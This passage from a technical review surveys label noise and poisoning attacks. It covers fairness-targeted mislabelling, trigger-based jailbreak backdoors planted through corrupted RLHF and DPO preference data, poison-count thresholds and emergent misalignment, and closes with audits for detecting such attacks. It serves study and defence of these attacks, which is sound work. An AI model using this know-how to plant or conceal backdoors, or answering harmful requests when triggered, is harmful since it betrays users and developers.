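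Wang and colleagues also offer two training methods that estimate each group's noise rates and correct for them. These reduced the disparity in most of their experiments. On a set of criminal records with four groups and 34% noise on average, the largest gap fell from 12.9 points to between 0.9 and 2.5, depending on the method and on whether the researchers supplied the true noise rates. However, one of the methods raised the gap on a small credit dataset from 2.7 points to more than 11. Both methods also raised the gap on the original Adult labels, with no errors added, from 0.5 points to more than 3.5.

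Part of the trouble may lie in the formula for converting measured rates to true ones. It assumes that, among people with the same label, the classifier's answers are unrelated to the true class. That may suit a model that has memorised its labels, but not a good classifier. With equally common classes and 30% symmetric noise, a perfect classifier has a measured true positive rate of 70% and a measured false positive rate of 30%. The formula would put its real true positive rate at 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, when it is 100%.

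### Errors aimed at one group

An attacker can make a classifier fail for a particular group with very few wrong labels. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who does this without changing the inputs that the trained classifier receives. The attacker doesn't need to see the training data, only similar data from the same source.

The attacker first chooses a group. If the data include details such as race or education, the attacker can define the group by a combination of them. Otherwise, the attacker trains a separate network and uses its internal representation of the inputs to cluster similar examples. The attacker then takes examples of the group from the similar data, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set. A classifier that can distinguish the group can learn the wrong label for it and stay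 accurate on everyone else.

On CIFAR-10, adding 126 images, or about 0.5% of the 25,000-image training set, produced an error rate of 74% in one cluster. Accuracy on the other images stayed close to that of a clean model. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs, the classifier was trained on 7,000 images to recognise gender. An attack with 29 images raised the error rate in one group by 50%.

Those are the most striking cases, and most groups were harder to attack. In a further test, the attacker added one mislabelled example for every member of the targeted group. The groups in the Adult dataset were combinations of education, race and gender with between 10 and 100 members.

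| Extra errors in the group | UTKFace | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest-hit group | 40.0 points | 46.7 points |
| Average of the five hardest-hit | 14.0 points | 21.0 points |
| Average of the ten hardest-hit | 8.6 points | 14.8 points |

Selecting the worst results afterwards exaggerates the effect, because error rates in groups this small vary a lot by chance. In the hardest-hit Adult group, adding twice as many wrong labels caused fewer extra errors (25 points), probably also by chance. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also found that groups in Adult differ widely in how vulnerable they are, even to stronger attacks that change inputs as well as labels.

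Attacks on groups this small would be hard to detect from overall accuracy, and Jagielski and colleagues proved that some kinds of model can't be protected against them. For example, if most of a group's labels are wrong, the rest of the data can't correct a nearest-neighbour classifier's answers for that group.

Their attacker adds examples, which an outside annotator can't do. But an annotator can relabel the group's existing examples, and the earlier calculation shows that changing only half of the group's labels removes all the information in them. *Fragile Giants* (2024) defines a label-flipping version of the attack. The annotator must be able to recognise the group, which is easy with photographs of faces and may be possible with job applications that include names.

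### Turning a fairness constraint against its owner

Some attacks target classifiers trained to be both accurate and fair. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) cites three sets of experiments from 2020 and 2021, by Solans, Chang, Mehrabi and their respective colleagues. These researchers used gradients to design poisoned training data that severely damaged such classifiers.

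In principle, an attacker needs to control only the labels for such an attack. In the example with foreign certificates, 30 wrong labels in group B made the constraint ruin the classifier for both groups, and this result didn't depend on B's share of the data. Suppose B makes up 4% of a training set of 50,000 applicants, with 1,000 qualified and 1,000 unqualified members. A dishonest annotator who labels 300 of the unqualified ones "qualified" changes 0.6% of all labels. A perfect classifier's measured true positive rate in B is again 77%, and under a strict constraint, a classifier without access to group membership can again do no better than choosing applicants at random.

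Owners usually allow a small gap. If the measured rates may differ by up to 2 percentage points, TPR can exceed FPR by at most 2/0.23, or about 8.7 points. If they may differ by up to 5 points, the limit is about 22. The classifier would still be nearly useless for all 50,000 applicants, even though 96% of them have correct labels.

An owner would certainly notice a failure like that and would probably drop the constraint, so the attack is better suited to sabotage than to hidden discrimination. Fewer wrong labels would do less damage and be harder to notice.

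### What an opponent can force on any learner

Konstantinov and Lampert proved that better training methods can't always solve the problem. They assume the malicious opponent described earlier, who here can also falsify the record of which group a person belongs to.

The proof uses two situations that look identical to the learner, as in Kearns and Li's spam example. Suppose 4% of applicants belong to a minority and η is 2%. About 1% of all applicants hold certificate X and another 1% hold certificate Y. In the first situation, the holders of X are qualified members of the minority and the holders of Y are unqualified members of the majority. In the second, the certificates are swapped. In both situations, all other members of the majority are qualified and all other members of the minority are unqualified. The learner has to choose between a rule that accepts holders of X and rejects holders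 of Y, and a rule that does the opposite.

The opponent adds false examples until both situations produce the same data, so more data wouldn't help the learner tell them apart. If the learner then picks the wrong rule, it rejects every qualified member of the minority. The minority's acceptance rate falls from 25.5% to zero and the majority's rises from 98.9% to 100%, so the demographic parity gap grows by about 27 points.

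In general, if the smaller group makes up a share p of the data, the opponent can increase the gap by

η / (2p(1 − p)(1 − η))

up to a maximum of 100 points, and cost the learner about η in accuracy. In another construction the learner keeps the best possible accuracy, and the gap still grows by η/(2p). For η = 2%, the increases are:

| Smaller group's share | Accuracy also falls | Accuracy stays at its best |
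|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10% | 11 points | 10 points |
| 4% | 27 points | 25 points |
| 1% | 100 points | 100 points |

The last column is more worrying because an owner who checks only accuracy won't see the bias. Konstantinov and Lampert point out that such a bias could go unnoticed for a long time, especially if the owner, for privacy reasons, doesn't record which group each person belongs to.

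For equal opportunity, the first formula becomes η/(2(1 − η)q), where q is the share of the data from qualified members of the smaller group. If q is 2%, replacing 1% of the examples can add a gap of about 25 percentage points.

These theorems guarantee that the opponent succeeds at least half of the time on some learning problem, but other datasets may be less vulnerable. The example is artificial because the learner has only two rules to choose from and the two groups differ enormously to begin with. Konstantinov and Lampert also describe learning algorithms that, with enough data, match these limits up to a constant factor. An annotator couldn't carry out this exact attack, because it requires changing certificates and group records as well as labels.

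### Learners that use chance

*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) gives a more hopeful answer, at least for accuracy. Its learner uses an ordinary classifier's decision for most people and accepts the rest with a fixed probability, regardless of their applications. This probability can differ between groups, so the learner can make small adjustments instead of switching from one rule to another.

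How much this helps depends on the fairness constraint. The losses below measure the drop in overall accuracy from the best fair classifier on uncorrupted data, leaving out constant factors.

| Constraint | Largest loss of accuracy | With η = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | η | 1% |
| Calibration within groups | η | 1% |
| Equal opportunity | √η | 10% |
| Equalised odds | does not shrink with η | large |
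| Predictive parity | does not shrink with η | large |

Under demographic parity, the opponent can do no more damage than without any fairness constraint. A smaller group's acceptance rate is easier to distort, but correcting the distortion affects fewer people. With η = 1% and a group that makes up 4% of the data, the opponent can shift the group's apparent acceptance rate by at most 20 points. The learner can offset this by changing its answers for 20% of the group, which is 0.8% of all applicants.

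Equal opportunity is harder to satisfy. Suppose the classifier accepts 95% of the qualified applicants in both groups and the opponent makes the smaller group's rate look like 100%. The learner doesn't know which examples are false, so it can't easily bring that rate back down. It can give up accuracy in the smaller group, which lowers overall accuracy by up to p, or accept more people in the larger group, which lowers it by roughly η/p. The opponent does best when the two losses are equal, which happens at p = √η.

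Under equalised odds or predictive parity, an opponent who targets a small group can ruin the classifier for everyone. If a group makes up about 1% of the data, an opponent with η = 1% can add a copy of each of its examples with the opposite label. No classifier can then do better than chance in that group, and either constraint requires the classifier to do just as badly on the other 99% of the data. Calibration avoids this because the classifier can give everyone in the small group a score of 50% and score everyone else as before.

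However, Blum and colleagues require their learner to be fair only on the corrupted data, and they guarantee only its accuracy. They acknowledge that the learner can keep its overall accuracy while the opponent destroys almost all the information about the smaller group. In the example with the two certificates, choosing between the two rules with a fair coin toss would reduce the increase in the gap from 27 points to 13, but half of the minority's qualified applicants would still lose their place.

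## Preference labels in the training of language models

Developers of language models want a chatbot to give helpful and harmless answers. No simple rule defines such answers, so annotators read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues note in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) that developers increasingly outsource this work.

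In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The reward model is in effect a two-class classifier of pairs. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2.2 means 90%. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that get high scores, without letting it drift too far from its starting point.

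Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. For each pair, it raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one.

The theory for random errors in two classes also applies to preference labels. If 90% of people prefer answer A and 20% of the labels flip at random, A wins 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74% of the comparisons. A reward model that fits these labels scores A 1.0 above the other answer instead of 2.2, so the answers keep their order and only the gap shrinks.

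### Disagreement is not the same as error

Annotators often disagree about which of two answers is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets that consist mostly of requests from real users. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and their preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators judged each of about 12,000 pairs, and their preferences diverged on 24%. Neither figure includes pairs on which the annotators had only slight preferences.

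More recent annotation shows similar variation. For *SocialArena* (2026), a test of language models' social intelligence, three annotators chose among four options. All three agreed on 39% of the items, only two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. Random guessing would have produced full agreement on about 6%.

These disagreement rates aren't enough to determine how many labels are wrong. If two annotators each make independent mistakes on 10% of pairs, they disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of them. But they could also disagree on 18% without making any mistakes, if their preferences differ on those pairs.

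Zhang and colleagues looked for the reasons in a small sample from each dataset. A pair could have several.

| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| A mistake in one of the answers | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. An annotator who prefers the short one hasn't made an error. Only the last row clearly involves something an annotator could have missed, and even there, two people may notice the same mistake but disagree about how much it matters.

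*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, which comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, from differences of belief and experience that developers should record. Published noise rates often mix the two. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, cite a finding that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences are noisy, meaning that they differ from a reference such as an expert's choice. The rates they collected for automatic judges ranged from 15% to about 41%. But experts have tastes too, so some of these supposed errors are probably differences of opinion.

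Majority voting hides disagreement among annotators. If 60% of people prefer short answers, a reward model fitted to the individual votes scores the short answer 0.4 higher. After a majority vote among many annotators, nearly every label favours the short answer, and the gap becomes much larger. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict annotators' combined scores on a five-point scale. It separated the two answers by 1.57 points on average where annotators agreed on the better one, and by 1.34 points where they strongly preferred opposite answers.

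### How much random noise is tolerable

Gao and colleagues tested random errors by flipping a chosen share of preference labels. They used DPO to train a language model with 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards, to summarise posts and hold conversations. A larger model supplied the preferences treated as correct and judged the results. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model's answer beat the same model's answer from before DPO.

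Each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still improved the model at 45% noise, with a win rate above 50%, but made it worse at 50% noise, where the labels contain no information.

In a more realistic test, errors were more common when the two answers were of similar quality. These errors did about as much harm as errors spread evenly. Stronger regularisation, which limits how far training can change the model, generally didn't help, but removing the least certain pairs helped against some kinds of noise.

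Real preference data contain errors even before researchers add noise. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that flipping 40% of the labels in a conversation dataset lowered DPO's accuracy at telling the chosen answer from the rejected one from 63.6% to 55.2%. The paper acknowledges that the original labels already contained some noise. If a quarter of them were wrong, flipping a random 40% would make 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 45% wrong, close to the 50% at which nothing can be learned.

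Researchers still mostly test random label flips at rates like these, including 20% and 40% in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026). Developers have little reason to worry about an extra 2% of random errors.

### Deliberately corrupted preferences

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, showed that deliberately chosen errors are far more dangerous to a reward model. Their attacker wants the finished chatbot to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger is present. In part of a public set of 42,537 pairs about harmlessness, they marked the harmful answer as the better one and added the trigger to the prompt, so the attack alters text as well as labels.

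The table gives the share of test pairs in which a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the harmless answer higher.

| Pairs corrupted | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With 212 corrupted pairs (0.5%), the reward model scored the harmful answer higher in most triggered pairs, and its ordinary accuracy didn't fall. A 13-billion-parameter reward model was just as vulnerable.

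The backdoor appeared in the final chatbot only when the attacker had corrupted about 5% of the pairs, ten times as many as it took to mislead the reward model. The chatbot was harder to corrupt because the language model writes its own answers during reinforcement learning, so it gets a high score for a harmful answer only if it happens to write one. An attack limited to a single harmful topic worked with 3% of the pairs corrupted. Both thresholds assume that nobody checks the labels and that the developer reuses the attacker's prompts for reinforcement learning.

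DPO has no second stage to weaken the attack. Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same dataset and found that corrupting 0.5% of the pairs, if the attacker chose them well, could do about as much damage as corrupting 4% to 5% at random. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of triggered answers at 3.4 out of 5 for the 0.5% attack, 3.4 for the random 4% attack and 2.9 for the random 5% attack. On a second measure, based on a reward model trained on clean data, the 0.5% attack was weaker than either random attack. The best pairs to corrupt differed from one language model to another, so an attacker would need to know a lot about the developer's model.

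These attacks also added a trigger to the prompts, which annotators can do only if they write the prompts themselves, as they did for this dataset. When Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels without altering any text, they had to flip a carefully chosen 25% of the pairs to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. This is far more than a buyer would overlook. However, they measured harmfulness across many topics. An attacker who targeted a single topic, such as a particular medicine, might need far fewer flips, as when the target is a small group in an ordinary classifier.

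Theoretical work also suggests that experimental thresholds aren't safe lower limits. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) shows that an attacker who only flips labels can sometimes reach the same reward function with fewer flips than an existing attack.

### Newer tests on more models

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, compared 22 language models with up to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO, so the results concern final models only. In one test, they corrupted 3% of the pairs to make the model mention a particular company or political subject when a trigger was present, which required adding the trigger and rewriting the chosen answers. In the other, they corrupted 5% to make the model less helpful or truthful when the trigger was present, which required adding the trigger and swapping the labels.

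| Model | Increase in unwanted mentions | Loss of helpfulness | Loss of truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5b | 8 points | 36 points | 2 points |
| Yi-1.5-9b | 1 point | 49 points | 11 points |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 18 points | 58 points | 12 points |
| Qwen-2.5-14b | 78 points | 53 points | 20 points |
| Qwen-1.5-14b | 82 points | 50 points | 11 points |

The first column shows an average over four subjects, in percentage points. The other columns come from an automatic scorer, which typically gave clean answers a helpfulness score of about 63 out of 100. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost exactly like clean ones.

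Yi-1.5-9b almost completely resisted the first attack but lost as much helpfulness as the others in the second, so resistance to one attack is weak evidence of resistance to another. Larger models weren't reliably safer. With 3% of the pairs corrupted, Llama-3-8b's mentions of one company increased by 5 to 97 points, depending only on the trigger.

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of corrupted pairs between 0.01% and 5%. For the same model and company, their fitted formula is

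log f = 143.37r − 7.41

where f is how often the model mentions the company and r is the share of corrupted pairs. This gives 0.06% with no corruption, 0.07% at r = 0.1%, 0.25% at 1% and 4.5% at 3%. They conclude that even a minimal amount of corrupted data can change a model's behaviour substantially, but in this case their own formula shows almost no effect until the share reaches a few per cent.

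Training methods designed for random errors offered little protection. In a test on Llama-2-7b, one of them, rDPO, reduced the average loss in helpfulness and harmlessness from 30 points to 28.6. IPO, another alternative to DPO, reduced it to 22.7.

In a newer test, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used the topic of AI as the trigger and trained models to express negative views of it. With 10% of the pairs corrupted, the models learned to assign higher probability to the attacker's preferred answers, but this carried over only partly to their responses to new prompts. An annotator wouldn't need to add this kind of trigger, since some prompts are already about AI, but would need pairs in which one answer already expressed a negative view of AI.

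Users who give feedback may be better placed than annotators to create such pairs. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single user, with only prompts and upvotes or downvotes, could lastingly change what a feedback-trained model told everyone. The changes included invented facts, false financial news and less secure computer code. The user chooses the prompts and can wait for the model to produce a useful answer, without editing any stored text.

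### A percentage or a count

A threshold of 0.5% could mean that an attacker needs one pair in every 200, or that about 212 pairs are enough regardless of the dataset's size. The difference matters more as datasets grow.

| Pairs in the dataset | Needed if the share matters | Needed if the count matters |
|---|---|---|
| 42,537 | 212 | 212 |
| 425,370 | 2,127 | 212 |
| 4,253,700 | 21,269 | 212 |

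The best evidence that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, comes from attacks on training text instead of preference labels. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text into which they had inserted a fixed number of malicious documents.

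In one study, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack failed with 100 documents.

These were whole documents written by the attacker, not labels. The backdoor was also narrow, in that it made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers didn't test whether it would survive the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, a backdoor switched the model from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

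The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a chatbot comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many malicious examples the attacker needed.

A simplified calculation shows why a count can matter. Suppose training goes once through N examples in batches of B, and K of the examples contain a trigger. On average, a share K/N of each batch contains it, so each batch strengthens the model's response to the trigger by c·K/N, where c is the effect of a batch made up entirely of such examples. There are N/B batches, which gives a total of

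(N/B) · c · K/N = cK/B

The effect of flipped labels on examples with a trigger does not depend on the size of the dataset. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they do little to oppose this effect. Correct labels on similar examples do oppose random errors. For flips without a trigger, the share of wrong labels should therefore matter, but it may be the share within one topic rather than in the whole dataset.

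A recent guarantee for DPO depends on the share of labels flipped. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who flips up to K of N labels. They remove the K pairs whose flips could affect training most, and prove a limit on the remaining damage that grows roughly in proportion to K/N when K is small. Their proof covers only a simple class of models, and the limit becomes weak if the remaining pairs provide little information about some feature, which is likely for a rare trigger.

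It is still unclear whether, in practice, an attack on preference data depends more on the share of corrupted pairs or on their number. Rando and Tramèr found that corrupting 3% of the pairs and training for two passes worked less well than corrupting 5% and training for one, and inferred that the share matters more. But they used the same dataset throughout, so the share and the number of corrupted pairs always rose together. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier attacks on preference data didn't vary the mixture of clean and corrupted examples. Until someone does, a developer with millions of pairs can't assume that an attacker would need to corrupt thousands of them.

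### Wrong answers in fine-tuning data

Developers also pay people to write example answers, then fine-tune a language model directly on them. Here a wrong "label" is a whole text that the model learns to imitate. Training on wrong answers in one field can make a model misbehave in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For instance, a model trained on bad car advice can give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

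*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became much less accurate and less safe when only 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect, and identifies 10% to 25% as the dangerous range. The comparison is with GPT-4o before any fine-tuning, so part of the loss may come from the fine-tuning itself. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found that broad misbehaviour depended on the share of incorrect data. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously wrong advice, and it is harder for buyers to spot. In one case, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misbehaviour caused by training on insecure computer code.

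Other models seem less susceptible. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually prevented the misalignment and kept over 90% of the performance on that task.

The measurements are also uncertain. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the reported rate of misbehaviour depends on the dataset, the model, the training set-up, the judge and the scoring threshold. A model that has become less capable can also look misaligned. The 10% figure therefore applies to GPT-4o under particular conditions and doesn't establish whether 2% wrong answers would be safe.

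## Checking labels bought from others

An owner who doesn't trust a supplier can check the labels before training on them. Checking works well against careless annotators, who make many mistakes that look odd even on their own. It works less well against someone who chose the errors deliberately, because the owner may have to find a few hundred wrong labels among tens of thousands without knowing what they have in common.

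### What the ordinary controls find

The simplest control is to have an expert check a random sample of the labels. If 2% of the labels in a batch are wrong, an expert who checks 200 will find four errors on average. But from four errors, the expert can only conclude with 95% confidence that the true noise rate is between about 0.5% and 5%.

Four errors are also too few to show whether they were deliberate. The attack by Xu and colleagues needed only 50 wrong labels in 50,000, and a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none of them. The owner would have to inspect about 3,000 labels for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a single wrong label would look like an accident.

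A concentrated attack is easier to spot. Dey and Islam repeated the FLIP attack on trucks with 3% of the labels changed. A sample of 200 labels from that attack would contain about six wrong ones, about five of them "deer". An expert who wrote down each mistake would become suspicious, but one who only counted them would report a noise rate of 3%. If the attacker had relabelled dogs as cats, all six errors would probably look like honest confusion.

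Test questions have the same limits. If the owner hides 500 of them among 50,000 images and a dishonest supplier changes 3% of all labels, the supplier gets about 15 questions wrong and scores 97%. A supplier who recognises the questions can answer them all correctly.

Repeated labelling costs more, but it also shows the direction of errors. At the three cents per ten images that Wei and colleagues paid, one pass over 50,000 images costs $150 and three passes cost $450. A cheaper option is to wait for the delivery and send a random 10% of the images to an unconnected second supplier. With the truck labels above, the suppliers would probably disagree on at least 100 of those 5,000 images, with the first answering "deer" and the second "truck". The owner would have good reason to investigate. With dogs and cats, the owner would first need to know how often honest suppliers disagree.

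### Confident learning

Software can search the whole dataset for suspicious labels. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a widely used method that needs only the labels and a classifier's predicted probabilities. Northcutt and other colleagues later used it to find the candidate errors in the ten test sets discussed earlier.

The method has four steps:

1. Split the data into four parts. Train a classifier on three of them and use it to predict the fourth, then rotate, so that no example's own label influences its prediction.
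2. For each class j, average the probability of j over all examples labelled j. This average is the threshold tⱼ.
3. If an example labelled i has a probability for another class j of at least tⱼ, count it as a likely j. If several classes pass their thresholds, including i, choose the most probable one.
4. Use the counts to estimate how often annotators label each class as each other class, delete the likely errors and retrain.

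For example, suppose a picture of a dog is labelled "fox". The thresholds are 0.6 for foxes and 0.8 for dogs, and an ideal classifier would give the picture a probability of 0.2 for "fox" and 0.9 for "dog". The method flags the label, and would still flag it if the real classifier's probability for "dog" were up to 0.1 too low. Separate thresholds help when a classifier is overconfident about one class, because that class then has a higher threshold.

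Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method can find every error exactly, but only under conditions that include class-dependent noise. Someone who chooses individual images to relabel breaks that assumption, and so do honest annotators who make more mistakes on ambiguous images.

On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, one version of the method found 86% of the errors, and 67% of the labels it flagged were wrong. In a set of 50,000 images, it would catch about 8,600 wrong labels and also flag about 4,200 correct ones. Deleting the flagged images and retraining still gave an accuracy of 91.1%, compared with 78.4% for a network trained on all the noisy labels.

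When errors are rarer, more of the flagged labels are false alarms for each wrong label caught. The 4,200 false alarms are about 10.6% of the correct labels. If the method flagged the same share at 2% noise, it would flag about 5,200 correct labels to catch 860 wrong ones. The actual number of false alarms would probably be lower, since the classifier would learn from better labels, but an owner should still expect to review many correct labels.

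A check on ImageNet supports this caution. Northcutt and colleagues had people review 500 labels flagged by the method, and only 58% had any problem. Some of those problems came from overlapping classes, such as "tub" and "bathtub", or from pictures with several objects, rather than from annotators' mistakes.

### Searching the trained network

Another kind of audit checks the trained network for traces of an attack. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced one for conventional backdoors. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its internal representation, before assigning it a class. Because a trigger strongly predicts the attacker's class, training tends to amplify it in these numbers, which separates the triggered images from others with the same label.

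The audit takes all the images with one label and finds the direction v in which their representations vary most. Each image gets the outlier score

((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

where R(x) is the image's representation and R̄ is the average for that label. The owner deletes the images with the highest scores and retrains. Tran and colleagues used this on CIFAR-10 and often removed every corrupted image. The remaining attack success was within one percentage point of the rate for a clean network.

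The theory behind the audit explains why it can miss a small attack. Suppose corrupted images make up a share ε of a class, and neither the corrupted nor the clean images have a standard deviation above σ in any direction. The audit is guaranteed to separate most of the corrupted images from the clean ones if the two groups' averages are at least σ · √(6/ε) apart. This distance is 5.5σ when ε is 20%, 11σ when it is 5% and 24.5σ when it is 1%. To decide how many images to delete, the owner also has to set an upper limit on the number of corrupted ones, and can only guess at it without knowing about the attack.

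*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) tries to make weaker traces visible. It estimates the average and spread of each class with methods that a minority of corrupted examples can't distort much. It then rescales the representations so that clean images vary about equally in every direction, which makes an unusual direction stand out more.

Label-only attacks make all these audits harder. The images contain no trigger, and by the end of training the network has learned to fit the wrong labels, so it may represent a truck labelled "deer" much as it represents real deer. Even so, Jha and colleagues tested three defences against FLIP and found that SPECTRE worked. According to Dey and Islam, it reduced the attack's success rate to 1.7%, and Jha and colleagues recommended it.

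### Using a network that never saw the labels

In an October 2026 preprint, Dey and Islam tested whether the difficulty lies in the audit's statistical test or in the representation it examines. They kept the test and the labels the same and changed only the network that represented the images. They compared the owner's ResNet-32, trained on the attacked labels, with DINOv2, a public image network trained on unlabelled pictures. DINOv2 wasn't trained on CIFAR-10's labels, so the attacker couldn't influence how it represented the images.

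A simple test for wrong labels is to find, for each image, the 20 images with the most similar representations and calculate what share of them have a different label. A truck labelled "deer" should have mostly trucks as neighbours, so this share should be high.

Dey and Islam used the AUROC to measure how well the scores work. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

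With 3% of the labels changed to make dogs look like cats, the test scored 0.546 using the attacked network's representations and 0.967 using DINOv2's. It scored 0.995 using those of a third network, which had the same design as the attacked one but was trained on correct labels. An owner who had correct labels wouldn't need an audit, but this comparison shows that the design didn't cause the low score. The score was low because the attacked network had learned to fit the wrong labels.

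Dey and Islam also ranked labels by how badly the attacked network fitted them, but this wasn't a good substitute. To find 90% of the attacker's changes this way, an owner would have had to delete 14,382 correctly labelled images in the truck attack and 29,393 in the dog attack.

Their best audit compares each image with the average representation of every class. The score is

max over c of (f · μ꜀) − f · μ_y

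where f is the image's representation, μ꜀ is the average for class c, and y is the image's current label. A high score means that another class fits the image better. Wrong labels distort the class averages, so the audit drops the 20% of images furthest from each average and recalculates it before scoring.

The researchers then deleted the suspicious images and trained a new network. The table shows averages over three training runs.

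| Attack and audit | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer, no audit | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks as deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks as deer, DINOv2 audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs as cats, no audit | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs as cats, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs as cats, DINOv2 audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

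SPECTRE stopped the truck attack, as Jha and colleagues had found, but deleted 20% of every class to do it. The DINOv2 audit deleted 6% of the data and brought accuracy to within half a point of the 92.6% that correct labels gave. Given the attacker's target class, which a real owner wouldn't know, SPECTRE would have been much more efficient, and roughly competitive with the DINOv2 audit on dogs and cats.

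The new audit also takes less computing time than SPECTRE. Running DINOv2 over all 50,000 images took 8% as long as training the classifier, and scoring them took less than a tenth of a second. SPECTRE first needs a classifier trained on the suspect labels, so the owner trains twice.

### Where the audit leaves a backdoor

About a quarter of the attack survived on three of the four class pairs. Dey and Islam tried to predict this by counting the images in the attacked class that had at least half of their neighbours in the target class. These images would fit in with their neighbours if given the target label.

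| Attack | Images that would fit in | Success without the audit | Success after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer | 0 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Cars as trucks | 72 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cats as dogs | 82 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dogs as cats | 265 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

Ordinary confusion between dogs and cats accounts for some of the last figure. Even so, the audit isn't reliable protection if a single successful attack would be serious. The count separated the easy pair from the three hard ones, but it didn't predict how much of the attack would survive on each hard pair. It was zero for 29 of the 90 possible pairs, and the researchers tested only one of those 29. They also calculated the count from correct labels, which a buyer may not have.

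Better detection scores didn't always lead to safer models. Dey and Islam ran confident learning and their own audit on the same DINOv2 representations. For dogs and cats, confident learning had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.959 compared with 0.951. But after each method deleted 2,728 images, the backdoor succeeded 67.3% of the time with confident learning and 25.7% with their audit.

This can happen because the AUROC covers the whole ranking, while the owner deletes only the top of it. With 1,500 wrong labels and 48,500 correct ones, an AUROC of 0.967 means that, on average, about 1,600 correct labels rank above each wrong one. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the list, was 0.35 for confident learning and 0.73 for the other audit. It isn't reliable either, because one version of the neighbour test scored higher than another on both measures and still left a more vulnerable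 model. The safest way to compare audits is to retrain the classifier on the labels each one keeps.

An independent network doesn't improve every audit. Activation clustering divides the images in each class into two groups and looks for a suspicious minority. It ignores the labels within a class and depends on a separation that the attacked network creates. Inside the target class of the dog attack, its AUROC fell from 0.903 on that network's representations to 0.122 on DINOv2's.

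The evidence comes from one small dataset, one kind of classifier, one working trigger and a noise rate of 3%. DINOv2 is unusually well suited to CIFAR-10. A nearest-neighbour classifier using its representations labels 96.3% of the images correctly, and Dey and Islam warn that DINOv2 may do much worse on medical scans or satellite pictures. An attacker who knows which audit the owner uses can also make that audit less effective.

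### Predictions with a guarantee

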